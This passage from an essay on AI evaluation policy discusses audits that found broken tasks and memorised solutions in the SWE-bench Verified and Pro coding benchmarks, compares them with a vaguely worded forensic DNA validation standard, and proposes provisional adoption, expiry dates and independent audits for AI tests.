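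Companies soon began reporting Verified scores when they launched models. Princeton researchers built a leaderboard for the new set and wrote on their page, *SWE-bench Verified*, that engineers had validated every task as "non-problematic". OpenAI had been more cautious when it released the set, warning that large models had probably seen some of the tasks in training because the tasks came from public code.

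By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. For another task, the description covered one fault but the tests checked for fixes to three.

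Those 82 tasks are 16 per cent of the full set. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84 per cent, so the best models had little room left to improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. The true rate may be higher than 16 per cent, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. Auditing those tasks is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it would miss many that accept wrong ones.

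OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the set, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Memorisation may not explain all 31 solutions.

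OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It had checked Pro for leaked solutions and found fewer than in Verified, but it hadn't yet audited Pro's tasks and tests as it had Verified's. Others also put work into Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes fixing faults in the testing software and reproducing OpenAI's results for one model to check the Center's set-up.

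On Pro's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Then, on 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found that 200 of these were broken (27 per cent of the benchmark). A separate review by engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken tasks (34 per cent). In one example from The Decoder, the task description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

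A model can pass a broken task. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, which means it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers considered all but 482 tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. Because the faults both raise and lower scores, nobody can correct the old results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

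OpenAI competes with other companies on these benchmarks, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that it announced the second audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are reasons to want an independent check. But in the first audit, OpenAI named tasks that anyone can look up, and it discredited a benchmark it had helped to create.

This history fits the first three steps of the mechanism well and the fourth only partly. OpenAI abandoned each benchmark soon after confirming its faults, so a large company can drop a de facto standard. A test that a law or a court relies on is harder to drop.

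### Complying with a standard but missing its purpose

American forensic laboratories use software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) / P(evidence if someone else did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it has to run its own validation study, partly to find out which samples the software can handle reliably. In 2020 a standards organisation published ASB 018, a standard for these studies, having followed the American National Standards Institute's rules on openness, balance and consensus.

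*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five audit reports from American laboratories with the standard ASB 018. All five audits could count as compliant when each requirement was read in the way most favourable to the laboratory, but all five fell short of the standard's stated aims.

For example, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the result. The standard was meant to cover the analyst's choices as well as the software. But two of the audits gave the software the true number of contributors. In another, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. According to that audit's report, a "trained analyst" would notice and correct the wrong results it produced, but the laboratory had not tested this.

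The audits were also supposed to set limits on when laboratories could use the software, based on the failures they found, but none did. Jin and colleagues blame vague requirements, such as those to "address" or "consider" a subject, which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing.

Judges use such audits when deciding whether to admit evidence. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the laboratory's established limits. In another, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence. If an audit sets no limits, a judge has less reason to exclude a bad result, and compliance with it makes that result look more trustworthy.

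The study shows what ASB 018 permits but doesn't measure how often laboratories take advantage of it. At least 91 American laboratories use the software, according to its developers, but Jin and colleagues found only five public reports. Only one of the five includes a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three are older than the standard. A strict assessor might also have rejected some of the audits. Even so, ASB 018 came out of the kind of open process that critics want for AI standards, and its requirements are still vague.

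An AI standard could easily have the same weakness. If it required developers to "consider" the judge's errors in a jailbreak test, a company could comply by writing a paragraph about them without measuring them.

### The case for adopting early

It may be impossible to validate a test before people adopt it, because many faults appear only when a lot of people use it. In 2024, three developers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, but they missed serious faults that became easier to find once much stronger models had tried the tasks many times. Some of the evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered the tasks came from the model's reasoning, which didn't exist when OpenAI released the benchmark. Likewise, Chanin could audit SAEBench's metrics only because the SAEBench team had released them.

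Some validity evidence also requires a test to be in use, so a regulator that insisted on this evidence before adopting any test would never adopt one. For example, to show that a safety score predicts real incidents, researchers need scores for many models and records of how those models behaved after release.

Until a shared test is validated, companies choose their own. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes SnowPR, a benchmark that the data company Snowflake built from 65 changes to its own code. This is a sensible way for Snowflake to choose a programming tool, because public benchmarks contain nothing like its 43 million lines of mostly Java and C++. But Snowflake also sells a coding agent, and one version of that agent got the highest score, solving 62 of the 65 tasks. Outsiders can't easily check whether the tasks happened to suit it. If every AI company tested safety this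 way, they could all report good results that nobody could compare.

A rough shared test can also be good enough to rank models. If 16 per cent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, two models that can solve 60 and 50 per cent of the others will score 50.4 and 42 per cent. Both scores are too low, but the models are still ranked correctly.

These are good arguments, but they are weaker for safety tests than for programming tests. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed, which raised the question of whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. When a model passes a safety test, its developer has much less reason to suspect the test. Programmers also find out quickly if a tool with a high score writes bad code. If a safety test misses a rare but dangerous behaviour, people may not find out until it causes harm.

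The ranking argument also depends on the faults affecting all models equally. If the weaker model in the example had memorised the solutions to the impossible tasks, its score would rise from 42 to 58 per cent and it would come first.

### Research, public claims and release decisions

Early adoption is usually right for research comparisons, because researchers can publish a rough test, let others look for faults and correct the results later. A mistake mainly wastes work. The waste can be large if a whole field optimises for the wrong thing, but other researchers are free to use a different test. Researchers should still check for leaked test items and measure the noise before trusting a small difference.

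For public claims, however, the case for waiting for validation is strong, because a company can avoid most of the harm from waiting by making a narrower claim. It can say that its model passed 80 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without saying that the model can fix 80 per cent of software faults. It can also report the attack success rate on a named set of prompts while researchers are still checking whether the set represents real attacks, but it shouldn't call the model safe on that basis.

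Release decisions are the hardest, because a company has to make them even when no validated test exists. Ignoring a rough test could mean ignoring a real warning. The best approach is probably to let a bad result stop or delay a release but not let a good result justify one by itself. OpenAI's original use of SWE-bench partly fit this approach, since it was only one of several benchmarks the company used to track a risk level.

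Even this approach depends on knowing which way a test tends to err. Impossible tasks make a dangerous ability look weaker. GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 per cent on the corrected version, so the original could have led OpenAI to underestimate a risk. Memorised solutions make an ability look stronger. It would be unwise for a law to set a fixed pass mark on an unvalidated test, because companies would have to meet it even after researchers had found the test's faults. A law could instead require companies to run the test, publish the result and explain how they responded to it.

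### Provisional status, evidence and expiry

A standards body could adopt a test provisionally and list the uses it has approved, for example research comparisons but not public claims. The approved uses should appear next to every published score, because a version number alone is not enough to show that a test is provisional. MLCommons numbered its first jailbreak benchmark 0.5 but still announced it as a new standard. A company that advertised a provisional score as proof of safety should lose the right to use the test's name.

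A test should remain provisional until its developers publish evidence of its validity. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist and suggest that developers publish their answers as an appendix, with a reason for every item they skip. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues also encourage conference reviewers to ask for uncertainty estimates, which would put pressure on researchers before a test becomes popular.

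Checklists can become a formality, as ASB 018 did. Yu and colleagues, who propose a checklist, warn that their suggested severity scales could lead to "premature standardization or co-optation for compliance theater". Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who is responsible for what, the minimum activities and the intermediate steps. A standard could require developers to have two people label 300 replies from each model and to publish the judge's error rates, rather than just to "consider" the judge's errors. An outsider could then check whether the developer had complied.

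An expiry date would require supporters of a test to show that it still works, instead of leaving critics to prove that it doesn't. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. A compulsory review after a year, when the best score was about 75 per cent, might have found the faults six months earlier. But a fixed date would be too slow for a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro, where scores rose by 57 points in eight months. A review should also start if scores approach the highest a model could legitimately reach, or if someone finds that models have memorised the items. If a law requires the test, the regulator needs a fallback so that companies still have a test to use when the original expires.

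### Audits and corrections

An independent audit doesn't have to cover every item. If auditors checked 100 items at random and found faults in 20, they could be 95 per cent confident that between about 12 and 28 per cent of all the items were faulty. That is precise enough to distinguish a poor benchmark from one with an error rate of 5 per cent. The sample should include items that models pass as well as ones they fail. OpenAI's first audit required at least 828 reviews (138 tasks with six engineers each), so a random sample could take much less work. AI agents can help too, but in the Pro audit they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers.

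*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the tests' hidden requirements, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. The second score is especially useful but needs careful interpretation. If a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and none of the 82 faulty ones, removing the faulty tasks would raise its score from 80 to 96 per cent. Part of that rise would occur because auditors chose which tasks to check by looking at which ones models failed.

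Someone also has to correct the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how this can work on a small scale. Epoch AI numbers and dates each version of its set-up, and records whether a change should affect the scores. When a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, Epoch AI retested key models and stopped showing older results by default, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

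But Epoch AI controls only its own version. In June 2026, four months after OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench's website still offered it "for reliable evaluation". A body that adopts a test should name one owner who can fix items, recalculate scores and withdraw the test, and should pay for that work after the launch. The owner shouldn't be a company whose models the test ranks. Outsiders should be able to report a fault publicly and get an answer by a fixed date. If the owner disputes the fault, an independent reviewer should decide.
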